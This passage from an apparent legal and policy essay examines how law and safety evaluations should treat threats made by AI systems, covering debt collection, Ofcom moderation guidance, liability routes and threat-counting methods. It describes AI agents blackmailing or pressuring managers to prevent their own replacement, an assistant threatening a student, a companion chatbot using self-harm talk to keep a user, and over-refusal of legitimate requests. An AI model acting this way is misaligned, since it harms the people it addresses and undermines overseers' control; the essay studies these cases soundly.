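| "Someone will come round and break your arm." | Unlawful, whether or not anyone means it |

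The fourth paragraph of section 1692e can apply to the debt caller in the first row even though the company doesn't control the police. It covers any "representation or implication" that failure to pay will lead to arrest, unless the arrest would be lawful and the collector or creditor intends it. The debtor doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company knew what the agent would say.

The company can still escape liability by showing that the violation was unintentional and resulted from a genuine error, despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors. A company that had never tested its voice agent or listened to its calls could hardly show this. This rule is close to the duty of care that Ayres and Balkin propose, except that the company must prove it took care.

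The second row is harder for a debtor to prove than the first. In the Seventh Circuit's *Owusumensah v. Cavalry Portfolio Servs., LLC* (2016), debtors argued that collectors who sued and later dropped the cases had never intended to go to trial. The judges replied that people drop lawsuits for many reasons, and that filing a lawsuit is not a threat to take it to trial. A debtor who hears "we will sue you" and then nothing more would need evidence about the company's practice, as Bentley had.

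These rules are narrow. According to the Justice Department's brief in *Jerman v. Carlisle, McNellie, Rini, Kramer & Ulrich LPA*, the Act does not apply to creditors who collect their own debts, so the debtor would need a different law if the lender ran the voice agent itself. Legislatures have also singled out employers and debt collectors because they have power over the people they address, so it doesn't follow that the same test should be used to send a stranger to prison.

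### Ofcom's shortcut

Ofcom, the British regulator, keeps the mental element but lets platforms infer it from the message. It tells moderators to start with whichever offence has the simplest requirements. For threats, this is usually the Scottish offence of threatening or abusive behaviour, the broadest on the list. A post can count as illegal content under a Scottish offence even if the sender, the reader and the platform are all in England, so moderators can use this offence across the United Kingdom.

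The moderator decides whether the post would be likely to cause a reasonable person fear or alarm. Nobody needs to have actually been alarmed, and a complaint alone is not proof. Relevant factors include whether the threat could realistically be carried out, how the people know each other, what was said earlier in the conversation, and how people normally talk on that platform. If a reasonable person would probably be alarmed, Ofcom says there are also reasonable grounds to infer the sender's state of mind. The moderator then only has to consider whether the behaviour was reasonable in the circumstances.

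Inferring the sender's state of mind from a reasonable listener's reaction usually makes sense, because someone who writes an alarming message can normally see that it is alarming. The inference fails when the sender lacks information that the reader has, as with the man whose text about his partner's daughter arrived months late. It is also doubtful when a machine wrote the message. The state of mind in question is then the controller's, and AI threats are difficult to judge because the controller may never have seen the message.

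For removing posts, that is acceptable. A wrong decision costs someone a post, which is a much smaller loss than a wrongful conviction.

### Who falls silent

In Counterman, the Supreme Court required proof of recklessness because fear of prosecution can silence lawful speakers. Ayres and Balkin answer that AI "is not chilled from expressing itself" and has no political liberty to protect. They are right about the model, which does not soften its language out of fear of legal costs.

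An AI system's developer may well worry about liability. A company that could be liable for any frightening output has good reason to make its model refuse to write a horror story or a novelist's ransom note, or to translate a threatening letter for a frightened woman. The company pays if a threat gets through, but loses little when it refuses a harmless request. Human speakers face a similar imbalance and keep quiet as a result, but one company's caution would affect millions of users, who can't choose to take the risk themselves.

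Ayres and Balkin conclude that listeners' rights don't change the result. They point out that if a newspaper knowingly publishes lies about a public figure, the law does not protect it merely because readers wanted the story. This example shows that listeners get no more protection than speakers, but it doesn't explain why someone who reads AI text should get less protection than someone who reads the same text written by a human.

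Dobson Santiago argues in *The Listener's First Amendment* that users have their own right to receive a chatbot's output, whether or not the chatbot counts as a speaker. The Supreme Court once struck down a restriction on foreign propaganda sent by mail because of the recipients' rights, even though the foreign governments that sent it had a doubtful claim to such rights themselves. Dobson Santiago would separate a product's design from the ideas it expresses so that the users' right doesn't block all regulation, but admits that a chatbot's design and its output are often the same thing.

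For threats, the separation supports a duty of care rather than liability for each frightening sentence. A developer that must test its essay checker for unprompted threats can still offer horror stories, but it might stop offering them if it had to pay whenever a reader was frightened.

Concern about silencing speakers was one reason for the recklessness rule, but Norton observes in *Fear and Free Speech* (2025) that the majority in Counterman also seemed to want to punish only blameworthy speakers. The same concern about blame led the Court in Elonis to reject negligence without relying on free speech. The argument that machines can't be silenced therefore doesn't justify imprisoning a developer for a message that nobody foresaw. It is a much better argument for damages, product rules and orders to fix a system, which don't carry the same blame.

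Norton mainly objects that the Court weighed speakers' fear of punishment but neglected the fear of their targets, which also silences people. Among female journalists who reported threats, harassment or attacks, 37% said they had avoided certain stories and 29% had thought about leaving the profession. In a 2024 survey, more than a third of local election officials knew of colleagues who had left at least partly because they feared for their safety. Counterman's lawyers and the majority offered no evidence that objective tests had silenced anyone, although most lower courts had used them for years.

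Norton helped represent Colorado in the case, so this is partly an advocate's argument, and the figure for journalists includes other abuse as well as threats. The argument is still good, and it is stronger when the speaker is a machine, because a machine can frighten its target but has no fear of its own to deter it from lawful speech. Any loss of lawful speech falls on developers and users instead.

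But the case for favouring targets doesn't apply equally to every machine. Norton thinks it is strongest when targets can neither answer back effectively nor get away. The student can close the hostile assistant's window, but the manager can't escape an agent that runs his company's email, and the debtor can't easily escape a company that has her telephone number and a claim against her.

### Which reasonable listener?

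The result of an objective test depends on who the imagined listener is. Ofcom's reasonable person is "not of abnormal sensitivity", but moderators must consider the target's characteristics, such as race or disability, particularly if the threat is about those characteristics. In debt cases, the Second Circuit uses the "least sophisticated consumer". That standard protects inexperienced and credulous people, but not those who read something bizarre into a letter. Colorado's test before Counterman, which Norton defends, referred to "an intended or foreseeable recipient".

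The Colorado wording suits AI systems best, because a company can foresee who will use its product or receive its messages. An adult who has spent an hour provoking a chatbot for fun has little reason to fear its reply. But if someone receives an email signed with a human name, a court should judge her reaction on the belief that a person wrote it. A company that hid the fact that a machine wrote the email shouldn't be able to argue afterwards that a machine's words were nothing to worry about.

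If a homework service admits 12-year-olds, the reasonable listener is sometimes a 12-year-old. A child may know that she is talking to a computer and still believe that it can find her house.

The test is harder to apply to a person in crisis, since the law normally disregards unusual sensitivity. But the Colorado factors included what the speaker knew about the target's vulnerabilities, and a chatbot's user has often described them in the conversation. If a man has written that he is afraid to go outside because someone is following him, "I can see you from here" is alarming in a way it would not be for most people. A court could count his disclosure as context without deciding whether the chatbot understood it. If he disclosed nothing, a court applying an objective test may find no threat in words that terrified him.

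### How people take hostile words from a machine

Reeves and Nass proposed that people respond to computers socially, much as they do to other people. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* examines this theory and doubts whether behaviour towards machines carries over into real life. Experiments on unpleasant machines partially support the theory.

In *Does it matter who is rude?*, Ludlage (2026) had 104 people chat for about four minutes with an AI model that was polite to some and rude to others. Some were told they were talking to another participant, and the rest were told it was a chatbot. Rudeness made people irritated and angry, and what they had been told about their partner made no significant difference. The study is a bachelor's thesis with too few people to rule out a moderate difference, and the model had instructions never to make threats.

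In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a less polite style of feedback from a chatbot made people feel that it threatened their freedom. The average rating was 2.83, compared with 2.00 for polite feedback, a large difference by the usual standards. But that rating measures a sense of being pushed around, not fear of harm.

People interpret a machine's motives differently from a person's. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), 59 people were shown replies that didn't fit the conversation. One group was told the replies came from a human, the other that they came from an AI. The AI group more often put the replies down to misunderstanding and less often to irony. A student who knows she is talking to a chatbot might likewise take "I am going to find you and hurt you" as a malfunction.

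Machines may also be worse at applying pressure. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned overdue borrowers to AI or human callers. On the first call they answered, borrowers who spoke to an AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. The callers also described the consequences of default, so warnings from a machine may have carried less weight. But the AI dated from around 2021, held shorter conversations and may just have been a poor caller, so a modern voice agent could be far more convincing.

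These results are compatible if words alone can make an insult hurt, but a threat hurts only when the listener also believes that something may follow. None of the four experiments tested a threat of violence, so they can't show how much less a threat frightens people who know the speaker is a machine. They do give a court reason not to assume that knowing this removes the harm.

### Disclaimers, role-play and tools

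A disclaimer helps only if it addresses the harm the listener fears. The student can't learn from "AI can make mistakes" whether the assistant can find her. She would find the same threat much less frightening if she had read "This assistant cannot contact anyone outside this chat" and had reason to believe it.

A true disclaimer can even make a message more threatening. The second letter to Bentley ended with the statement that no legal action "has been or is now being taken" against her. The Second Circuit held that this strengthened the threat because it implied that action might come later. In another debt case, a judge held that disclaimers on the back of a law firm's letters did not undo the impression that the firm might sue.

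Role-play changes what is reasonable to fear as long as the user knows what she has agreed to and can stop it. The villain on the stairs frightens her in the way she asked for. The case is less clear with companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner over months. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) had a companion based on a character from a book. It became possessive and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she wanted to end the relationship, it talked about self-harm and suicide and begged her not to leave.

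If the companion implied that it would hurt itself unless she stayed, the message conveyed a threat to someone she cared about, even though the companion was a character. No reasonable adult would expect a death to follow, but the message could still keep her in the relationship through grief or guilt. A test based on fear of real harm would miss it, while a test like the one in the debt-collection law, which also covers abuse and deception, would be more likely to catch it.

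Access to tools matters most when the listener knows about it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports four experiments in which an AI's autonomy drove how much harm people thought it might do. The participants were judging AI systems, not threatening messages, but Ofcom's guidance similarly treats a threat as more alarming if someone could realistically carry it out.

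A listener often can't tell what the system is able to do. The student doesn't know which tools the assistant has, and a bluff can frighten her as much as a threat it could carry out. A court should therefore ask what a reasonable person in her position would have believed. That belief will change as the technology does. In early 2023, a well-informed user could dismiss Bing's threat to report him, but he would have less reason to dismiss the same words from an agent today.

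## How should safety evaluations count threats by AI systems?

A court considering a single message has time to ask what the recipient believed, but a developer testing a new model has millions of outputs to assess. The developer wants to know how often the model threatens people, and the answer depends heavily on what the developer counts as a threat.

### Four measurements in one score

An evaluation can measure whether an output contains threatening words, whether the system used a threat as a means to a goal, whether it could have carried out the threat, and how much the message would probably frighten its recipient.

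The story villain's line about the knife is worded as a threat but has no other feature of one. The blackmailing agent's email may be polite, but it serves a goal, the agent can act on it, and the manager has good reason to be afraid. The hostile assistant's message is worded as a threat and may well frighten the student, though the assistant can't reach her and probably gains nothing by scaring her.

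A single "threat" score combines these different kinds of output. Suppose an evaluation flags 100 outputs from one model, of which 95 are threats by villains in stories that users asked for and 5 are unprompted threats to users. It flags 40 outputs from a second model, of which 30 are blackmail emails. The first model looks two and a half times as bad if judged only by its score. Its developer could also cut that score by 95% by making the model refuse to write horror, without preventing any of the unprompted threats to users.

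### What each method captures

Toxicity scoring, the method behind Perspective, rates the words of an output. It takes little enough computing power to run on every output, but it gives a fictional villain's threat much the same score as a threat from a hostile assistant.

A language model used as a judge can read the whole conversation, so it can often detect that the user asked for a villain. It can also answer separate questions about one output, such as who would do the harm and whether the recipient would know that the system has no tools. Its answer about whether the recipient would be afraid is only a prediction, so an evaluator would need to check a sample of these predictions against the reactions of people like the real users, including children if children use the product.

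Scripted scenarios, such as the blackmail experiments, are the best way to find out whether a threat serves a goal, because the experimenter can repeat the scene and change one fact at a time. They also show whether the system can use its tools to carry out the threat. But how often a system makes threats in these scenarios is a poor guide to how often it does so in everyday use.

Reviewing real conversations is the only one of these methods that can show how often threats occur in ordinary use and how people respond to them. But threats are rare. If ten outputs in a million are threats, a reviewer who reads 10,000 random outputs has about a 90% chance of finding none. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below ten in a million, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 random outputs without finding a threat. Developers will therefore want a classifier to select outputs for reviewers,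 who will then miss any threats the classifier misses. User complaints can reveal some of these. Complaints are less useful for agents, because someone who gets a threatening email from an agent may not know which company to complain to.

### Ten threats in a million outputs

The figures from ThreatCore show what happens when a classifier does the choosing. Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which ten are explicit threats and the rest are harmless. Bruni and colleagues found that Perspective, with a cut-off of 0.7, caught 22.1% of explicit threats and wrongly flagged 0.7% of non-threats. At those rates it would find

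10 × 0.221 ≈ 2 threats

and also flag

999,990 × 0.007 ≈ 7,000 harmless texts.

A reviewer would have to read about 3,200 flagged texts for every real threat and would never see the other eight threats.

On ThreatCore itself, 96.2% of the texts that Perspective flagged were explicit threats. The classifier is the same in both calculations, but explicit threats made up about a third of ThreatCore, so there were many to find and relatively few harmless texts to flag by mistake. High precision on a balanced dataset is therefore very weak evidence of how well a classifier will perform where threats are rare.

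The language models that Bruni and colleagues tested would find more of the ten threats, but at a much higher price.

| System | Threats found, out of 10 | Harmless texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged per threat found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | about 2 | 7,000 | 3,200 |
| Phi-4 14B | about 7 | 142,000 | 19,000 |
| Phi-4 14B, after identifying actor, action and victim | about 7 | 205,000 | 30,000 |
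| GPT-oss 20B | about 8 | 342,000 | 44,000 |

At 30 seconds a text, one person could check Perspective's false alarms in about 58 hours. Checking those from GPT-oss would take 2,850 hours.

These false-alarm rates were measured on ThreatCore's non-threats, many of which are abusive. They are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary chatbot, which mostly writes recipes, code and corrected essays. But even if Perspective's rate on such material were 0.01%, seventy times lower than on ThreatCore, it would flag about 100 harmless texts for every two threats it found. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 450,000 harmless texts. ThreatCore has roughly 9,300 non-threats, far too few to show whether any classifier is that accurate. On a service whose users write a lot of crime fiction, the false-alarm rate might be higher than ThreatCore suggests.

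The arithmetic matters most when a developer compares two versions of a model. If a new version made twice as many threats, 20 in a million instead of 10, Perspective's total would rise from about 7,002 flags to about 7,004. Chance alone would move the total by about 80 from one test to the next. A graph of flagged outputs could stay flat while the number of threats doubled, or rise because more users were writing thrillers. Perspective is about to close, but a replacement would have the same problem unless its false-alarm rate were far lower.

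Evaluators can do better by using the classifier as a first filter, then passing what it flags to a slower judge and then to people. People also need to read a random sample of what the filter let through, which is the only way to find missed threats like "2 hours left". It helps to sample more heavily from the kinds of conversation where threats are more common, as long as the final estimate corrects for this.

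### When the user asked for a threat

Sometimes a threatening text is the correct response. A novelist needs a ransom note, a court interpreter needs an accurate translation, and a teacher needs examples for a lesson about bullying. Bruni and colleagues also needed threatening text for their research on detecting threats. They could not test GPT-4o mini or Grok-3 with the method that identifies actor, action and victim, because the safety filters on the service they used stopped the models from writing the violent act.

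An evaluation that rewards only refusals will encourage models to refuse acceptable requests, so the test set should also include requests for which a threatening text is the right response, and count refusing them as an error. Developers already measure both kinds of mistake for harmful requests in general. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's figures for GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model. Depending on the test, it refused between 85% and 99% of the requests it should have refused, but complied with only 71% to 85% of those it should have accepted. The acceptable requests were presumably chosen to look suspicious, so the model would have refused ordinary users less often.

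The drafted letter is different because the tenant plans to send it. The chatbot is helping a human make a threat, so the failure should be counted with other help for wrongdoing, such as writing a phishing email. The evaluator should ask what the chatbot could tell from the conversation. A real name and address, a real dispute and a plan to post the letter all suggest a real victim. A user can hide this by claiming that the letter is for a novel, and a chatbot that believes a plausible lie has made a smaller mistake than one that knowingly helps to frighten a landlord.

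A threat is the system's own act when nobody asked for one. A simple check is to rerun the conversation without the suspected request. If the user asked for a horror story, and the man on the stairs disappears when the request is for a love story instead, the request explains him. The hostile assistant's conversation contains no such request, so the threat is the system's own act.

A threat made in role-play can become the system's own act if the system ignores a request to stop, or if the threat reaches someone who never agreed to the role-play. Suppose a user asks an agent to play a gangster, and the agent, still in character, emails a threat to a real shopkeeper in the user's address book. The user didn't ask for the email, and the shopkeeper doesn't know about the role-play. An evaluator who excused everything written in character would miss this case.

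### Would it be an offence if a human had sent it?

Evaluations could count an output as a threat if it would be an offence for a human to send the same message in the same circumstances. Some legislators already use this kind of rule. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, covers unsupervised conduct by a model that would be extortion "if the conduct had been committed by a human", according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. An amendment on the New York State Senate's website uses the same wording for that state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the EU code lists "lawlessness" among the model tendencies that can create serious risks.

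The American laws don't help with counting ordinary threats because they apply to catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. An agent that blackmails one manager falls far below these thresholds.

O'Keefe and colleagues want a much broader version. They argue that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, without making them legal persons or giving them rights, and that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions. They concede that we blame the stabber and not the knife, but they think that if a knife could tell it was about to be used for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to.

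Most threat offences require a mental state, so anyone who applies the rule must decide what mental state to attribute to the imaginary human. O'Keefe and colleagues offer several answers. An evaluator could treat an agent as knowing any information it received during the task, and could treat its instructions as evidence of its intent. The agent's written reasoning is also evidence, much like a person's note explaining their actions, but O'Keefe and colleagues advise caution about clearing an agent merely because its reasoning contains no guilty thoughts. Research into the internal workings of models might eventually show whether a model foresaw a result and treated it as a reason to act. A court or evaluator could also weigh all of this evidence together, as some scholars suggest for companies.

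They also suggest leaving out the mental element. An agent would break the rule if it did the prohibited act where a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected the harm. Their example is a fraud offence, which they call "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from the human offence. A "threat*" would then be a message that conveys a threat, sent where a reasonable person who knew what the agent knew would have expected it to cause fear. They don't claim to know which of these approaches is best.

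The asterisk version is the most practical for evaluation because evaluators can apply it without settling whether a model has intentions. It resembles negligence, which is a poor basis for sending someone to prison, but evaluations don't impose criminal punishment. Under this version, a violent sentence counts as a threat only if it conveys one in context.

The rule has other weaknesses because it relies on an imaginary human. A human who writes "I am going to find you and hurt you" has a body and can travel to the recipient. An evaluator who imagines an ordinary person in the hostile assistant's place will therefore overestimate how dangerous the message is. It would be fairer to imagine a person with the same access as the system, writing to someone who believes what the student believes.

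The more serious mistake is to pass a threat that should be flagged because a human could legally make it. A human employee may normally tell his manager, "If you bring in that new software, I'm leaving." But an AI agent that told its manager it would stop running the payroll unless he cancelled its replacement would be resisting control by the people responsible for it, and a safety team should want to know even if the human version is legal. Bing's threat to report Marvin von Hagen to the authorities would pass the human-equivalent rule for the same reason. Evaluators can use the rule to identify some outputs as clearly unacceptable, but an output that passes isn't necessarily safe.

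The answer also depends on which law the evaluator chooses. A test limited to American crimes could miss the debt caller's false claim about arrest, while a test based on Scottish criminal law might catch it.

### Rules wider than the law

Online platforms face a similar choice about whether to judge intent, and the law gives them a reason not to. *The Bypass Strategy* (2024), an academic article about the draft British guidance, explains that a platform can avoid assessing each sender's state of mind and possible defences by banning a wider category of posts that includes all the illegal ones.

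The Online Safety Act does not require a platform to judge whether posts are illegal, provided that its own terms ban at least as much as the law does and it applies them properly. Ofcom kept this option in its final guidance. In *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), Ofcom said it thought many services would rely on their own terms or combine them with judgments about illegality.

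People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and moderators see fragments of text with little background. A moderator may have seconds to decide whether a post is a threat, while courts can take years. In January 2010, a man joked on Twitter about blowing up Robin Hood Airport. A court convicted him, and he did not win his final appeal until 2012.

This burdens people who have done nothing illegal. *The Bypass Strategy* imagines a platform that removes anything in the form of a threat, even when it is plainly sarcastic. It would remove the joke about the airport and "I'm going to kill you if you tell Mum." The state could not punish these speakers, but its rules would have given a private company a strong incentive to silence them. The article stresses that this may not happen, since platforms also face public pressure to leave posts up. Ofcom responds that platforms are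 free to ban lawful posts, though it encourages them to consider the effect on what users can say.

Even so, the article prefers wide rules because it considers judging the legality of every post unworkable. It asks Ofcom to say how much error is tolerable, advise on protecting free expression under wide rules, and publish model terms that go no further than necessary. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom consulted between July and October 2026 on guidance about terms of service.

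AI developers have the same incentive as platforms to ban threatening language altogether, but less justification for doing so. A platform knows little about a stranger's post and can't make him write it again under different conditions, whereas a developer can keep the whole conversation, the system's instructions and a record of the tools it used, and can rerun the scenario to test what purpose the threat served. Doing this for every output would take too much work, but it is feasible for the few that remain after the earlier filters.

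Developers can also separate measuring from blocking. A wide definition of a threat does little harm in an evaluation if people then sort the results, because users still get the stories that evaluators label harmless. It does harm when a developer trains the model to reduce the unsorted total or uses the same definition to block replies. *The Bypass Strategy*'s question about tolerable error also applies here. A developer that publishes a threat rate should also publish how many threats its method misses and how many harmless texts it flags.

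### A label with separate fields

Instead of one score, an evaluator could record six things about each output:

- **Harm conveyed:** what the message announces, and against whom.
- **Origin:** whether the text is a requested performance, help with a human's threat, or the system's own act.
- **Purpose:** whether the threat was a means to a goal, and whose goal it was.
- **Ability:** whether the system, or the person it is helping, could carry the threat out.
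- **Likely fear:** how a reasonable recipient would react, given what they know about the speaker.
- **Human equivalent:** whether the message would be unlawful if a human with the same access had sent it, and under which law.

The five test cases might look like this:

| Field | Drafted letter | Hostile assistant | Blackmailing agent | Story villain | Debt caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm conveyed | Damage to the landlord's windows | Violence against the student | Exposure of the manager's lie | Violence against a character based on the user | Arrest of the debtor |
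| Origin | Help with a human's threat | System's own act | System's own act | Requested performance | System's own act, unless the company scripted it |
| Purpose | The tenant's: to get his deposit back | None apparent | To prevent its replacement | To tell the story | To obtain payment today |
| Ability | The tenant can do it | None | Can email the board | None | Neither the agent nor the company can order an arrest |
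| Likely fear | High | Depends on her age and what she knows about its tools | High | Only the kind she asked for | High |
| Human equivalent | Possibly unlawful help with a threat | Probably an offence | Probably blackmail | Lawful | Unlawful debt collection in the US |

Evaluators should also record the evidence for each entry. "To prevent its replacement" is only a guess if the evaluator has read one email, but it becomes a finding if the system stops blackmailing when the replacement has already been cancelled. "None apparent" for the hostile assistant could mean that nobody has looked. Two people should label a sample independently, as Bruni and colleagues' annotators did, and measure their agreement on each field separately, because they will probably agree more often about the harm than about the fear.

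The evaluator can then report how many threats the system itself made per million outputs, how many of those it could have carried out, and how often it helped with a human's threat when asked. The evaluator should report results from scripted scenarios separately, because a rate per hundred runs of a staged crisis can't be added to a rate per million ordinary replies.

Some entries will go out of date even if the model stays the same. For example, if the developer gives the essay checker an email account and web search, "None" may no longer be the right entry under ability for "I am going to find you and hurt you."

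## Who is liable when an AI system threatens someone?

An evaluator can record that the hostile assistant threatened a student without deciding who is liable. A court needs a defendant, and the assistant can't be one because it is not a legal person and has no money. The possible defendants are therefore the user, the deployer and the developer.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, described early on how all three might escape liability. American law seldom holds anyone liable for harmful words unless the speaker had a particular state of mind. In their view, a model has no state of mind, and the people who built it usually know nothing about a particular output. They listed threats among the harms chatbots had already produced, but analysed defamation, help with crimes and wrongful death. Courts have since ruled on several disputes about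 AI output, but none of the main rulings concerns a threat, so the law on AI threats still has to be inferred from other cases.

| Route | State of mind required | Likely defendant | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal threat offence | In the US, at least recklessness about how others will take the words | A user who asked for the threat | If nobody asked for it, nobody may have been reckless |
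| Infliction of emotional distress | Intention to cause severe distress, or recklessness about it | A user, or a company that ignored complaints | The conduct must be outrageous |
| Negligence | None; a lack of reasonable care is enough | The deployer or developer | Courts limit compensation for fright alone |
| Product liability | Usually none; the product must be defective | The developer, deployer or a supplier of components | Courts don't normally treat words as a product |
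| Consumer protection | Often none | The company that markets the system | The claim needs an unfair or misleading business practice |

### Criminal offences

The easiest person to prosecute is a user who asked a chatbot for a threat and then sent it. A prosecutor could also accuse the chatbot's maker of helping, but American courts require a close connection between the helper and the crime. In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, a civil case from 1997, a federal appeals court allowed a claim against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which a reader had used to murder three people. The publisher had formally conceded that it intended to assist criminals, and the judges expected few other publishers to make that concession.

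In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub. The companies knew the Islamic State group used their services, but the victims' families could not show a close enough connection between the companies and the attack. A developer that knows some users want threatening letters is in a similar position. Henderson and colleagues thought liability was most likely to arise from training. A company might knowingly make its model better at helping with crimes by telling staff to reward helpful answers to every request, including criminal ones.

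Courts sometimes treat "willful blindness" as knowledge, which limits the advantage a company gains by not checking whether its system makes threats. The defendant must believe that something is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer might meet this standard if it cancelled a test because its engineers had warned that the test would reveal threats, but not if it never thought of testing for them.

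When an AI system produces a threat that nobody asked for, the prosecutor must still decide who made the threat. According to Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit ruled in the summer of 2026 that when an AI agent gets into a computer system, a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Identifying that person is the hard part. A court could read the federal threat statute the same way and hold that a person "transmits" an agent's email, but it would still have to find that this person had the required state of mind.

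### Emotional distress and negligence

The target of a threat can also sue. The American tort of intentional infliction of emotional distress covers extreme and outrageous conduct that intentionally or recklessly causes someone severe distress. A man who kept sending the student messages like the hostile assistant's might well be liable. But the company behind the assistant released a homework tool that occasionally threatens people, which a jury may find careless but not outrageous.

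The claim failed in Garcia v. Character Technologies, an early and much-cited ruling on harm from a chatbot. A 14-year-old boy in Florida had killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and his mother alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge let most of her claims proceed but dismissed the one for emotional distress. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a law professor's critique on Eric Goldman's blog, says the claim was dismissed because the company's conduct was not outrageous and was directed at the boy, not his mother. The student could meet the requirement that the conduct be directed at her, because the assistant addressed her, but she would have trouble showing that it was outrageous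 unless the company had ignored earlier complaints.

A negligence claim does not depend on what anyone thought about the message. In Garcia, Judge Anne Conway allowed the negligence claim because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control it. Henderson and colleagues had asked whether a company must foresee only that its chatbot will hurt somebody, or that it will hurt this person in this way.

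OpenAI favours the narrower view in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman whose husband died there alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. That argument would be weaker in a case about an unprompted threat, because the harm would not depend on a user's secret plan, and every developer has known that chatbots can threaten users since Bing's did so in 2023.

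The student's bigger problem is showing an injury that courts will compensate. American courts limit negligence claims for fright alone. Depending on the state, she may need a physical injury, physical symptoms or a narrow escape from physical danger. She has a claim worth bringing if she runs out of the house in terror and breaks her ankle, but she may have none if she only sleeps badly for a month.

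### Defective products and misleading claims

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without intending or knowing about the harm. But courts have rarely treated words as products. Henderson and colleagues mention a publisher that was not held liable when its mushroom encyclopedia showed a deadly species as edible.

Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expression. She also let the claim against Google continue on the theory that Google had supplied a component. Eric Goldman's blog calls the distinction between design and expression illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. It also warns that the component theory could make any model supplier liable for what other firms build with its model.

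A threat makes this distinction harder to apply, because the one sentence the student is complaining about is also her best evidence that the testing or the filter was inadequate. But the distinction is easier to defend here than in a case about persuasive or gloomy fiction. Threatening people is no part of what an essay checker offers, so a jury doesn't have to judge the worth of any idea to decide that it shouldn't threaten them. Congress could settle the point. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) describes the AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would apply product liability to AI systems and let victims sue developers.

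Consumer-protection laws concern how a company does business, so a state can rely on them without proving that anyone meant to frighten a user. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states filed separately but shared lawyers, and that their filings contain large identical passages. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas also sued that month, accusing the company of releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children.

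These are allegations, and they don't centre on threats. A state could bring a similar case if a company advertised a tutor as safe for children while its own tests showed that it sometimes threatened them. The company might have to pay a penalty or be ordered to fix the product. This kind of case suits people who chose the product and relied on the company's claims about it, but a manager who gets a blackmail email from an AI agent may never have seen an advertisement for it.

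### Is the output protected speech?

Defendants in the United States can argue that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson took that view in a 2023 article, *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*. They reasoned that a program has no rights, but the company that made it does, and so do the people who use it to read and write. The law professor Peter Salib has argued that AI outputs are not protected speech because no person with rights communicates through them. In a brief in Garcia, the Colorado law clinic TLPC made the related argument that a model's output lacks human intent and results from statistical methods.

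Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech at all. She thought the company had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining why the comparison held. Goldman replies that words strung together are plainly speech and that the real question is who is speaking. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief arguing that Conway had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new technology. The parties later settled, so no appeal court reviewed her decision.

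Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech affects the state of mind that a claimant must prove, even though the First Amendment doesn't protect true threats. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that calling something speech "doesn't mean it's not also incitement or threats". If the output is protected speech, Counterman's recklessness rule presumably applies to it, and may apply in civil cases too. A company that was merely careless could then defeat a claim over a threatening sentence. If the output is not protected, a legislature can impose liability for carelessness, or without any fault.

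The same dispute affects fiction differently. Volokh observed that *Romeo and Juliet* romanticizes teenage suicide, and argued that writers should not have to fear a jury's verdict just because a tiny fraction of the audience might act on it. A developer whose chatbot writes frightening stories on request has a good claim to that protection, but a much weaker one if the chatbot threatens a user who asked for help with punctuation.

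### Does Section 230 apply?

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects online services from most liability for content that someone else provides. For example, a forum is not normally liable for a threat one member posts about another. Section 230 does not protect services from federal criminal charges, so it matters mainly in civil suits and state prosecutions.

Henderson and colleagues argued that the protection depends on how much of the text the system itself wrote. A tool that only quotes web pages resembles a search engine, which courts have often protected. A model that composes new sentences probably isn't protected, particularly if the company trained it on answers written by its own staff. If a user pastes in a threat and asks the system to correct the spelling, the user has provided most of the content, but if the system composes "I am going to find you and hurt you" itself,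 the system is the only source of the threat.

This creates an odd incentive, because a company may lose its protection if it rewrites a stranger's vicious words to be less harmful, but keep it if it repeats them unchanged. Another part of the section protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, and Henderson and colleagues suggest reading it so that companies don't face more liability for trying to improve their output.

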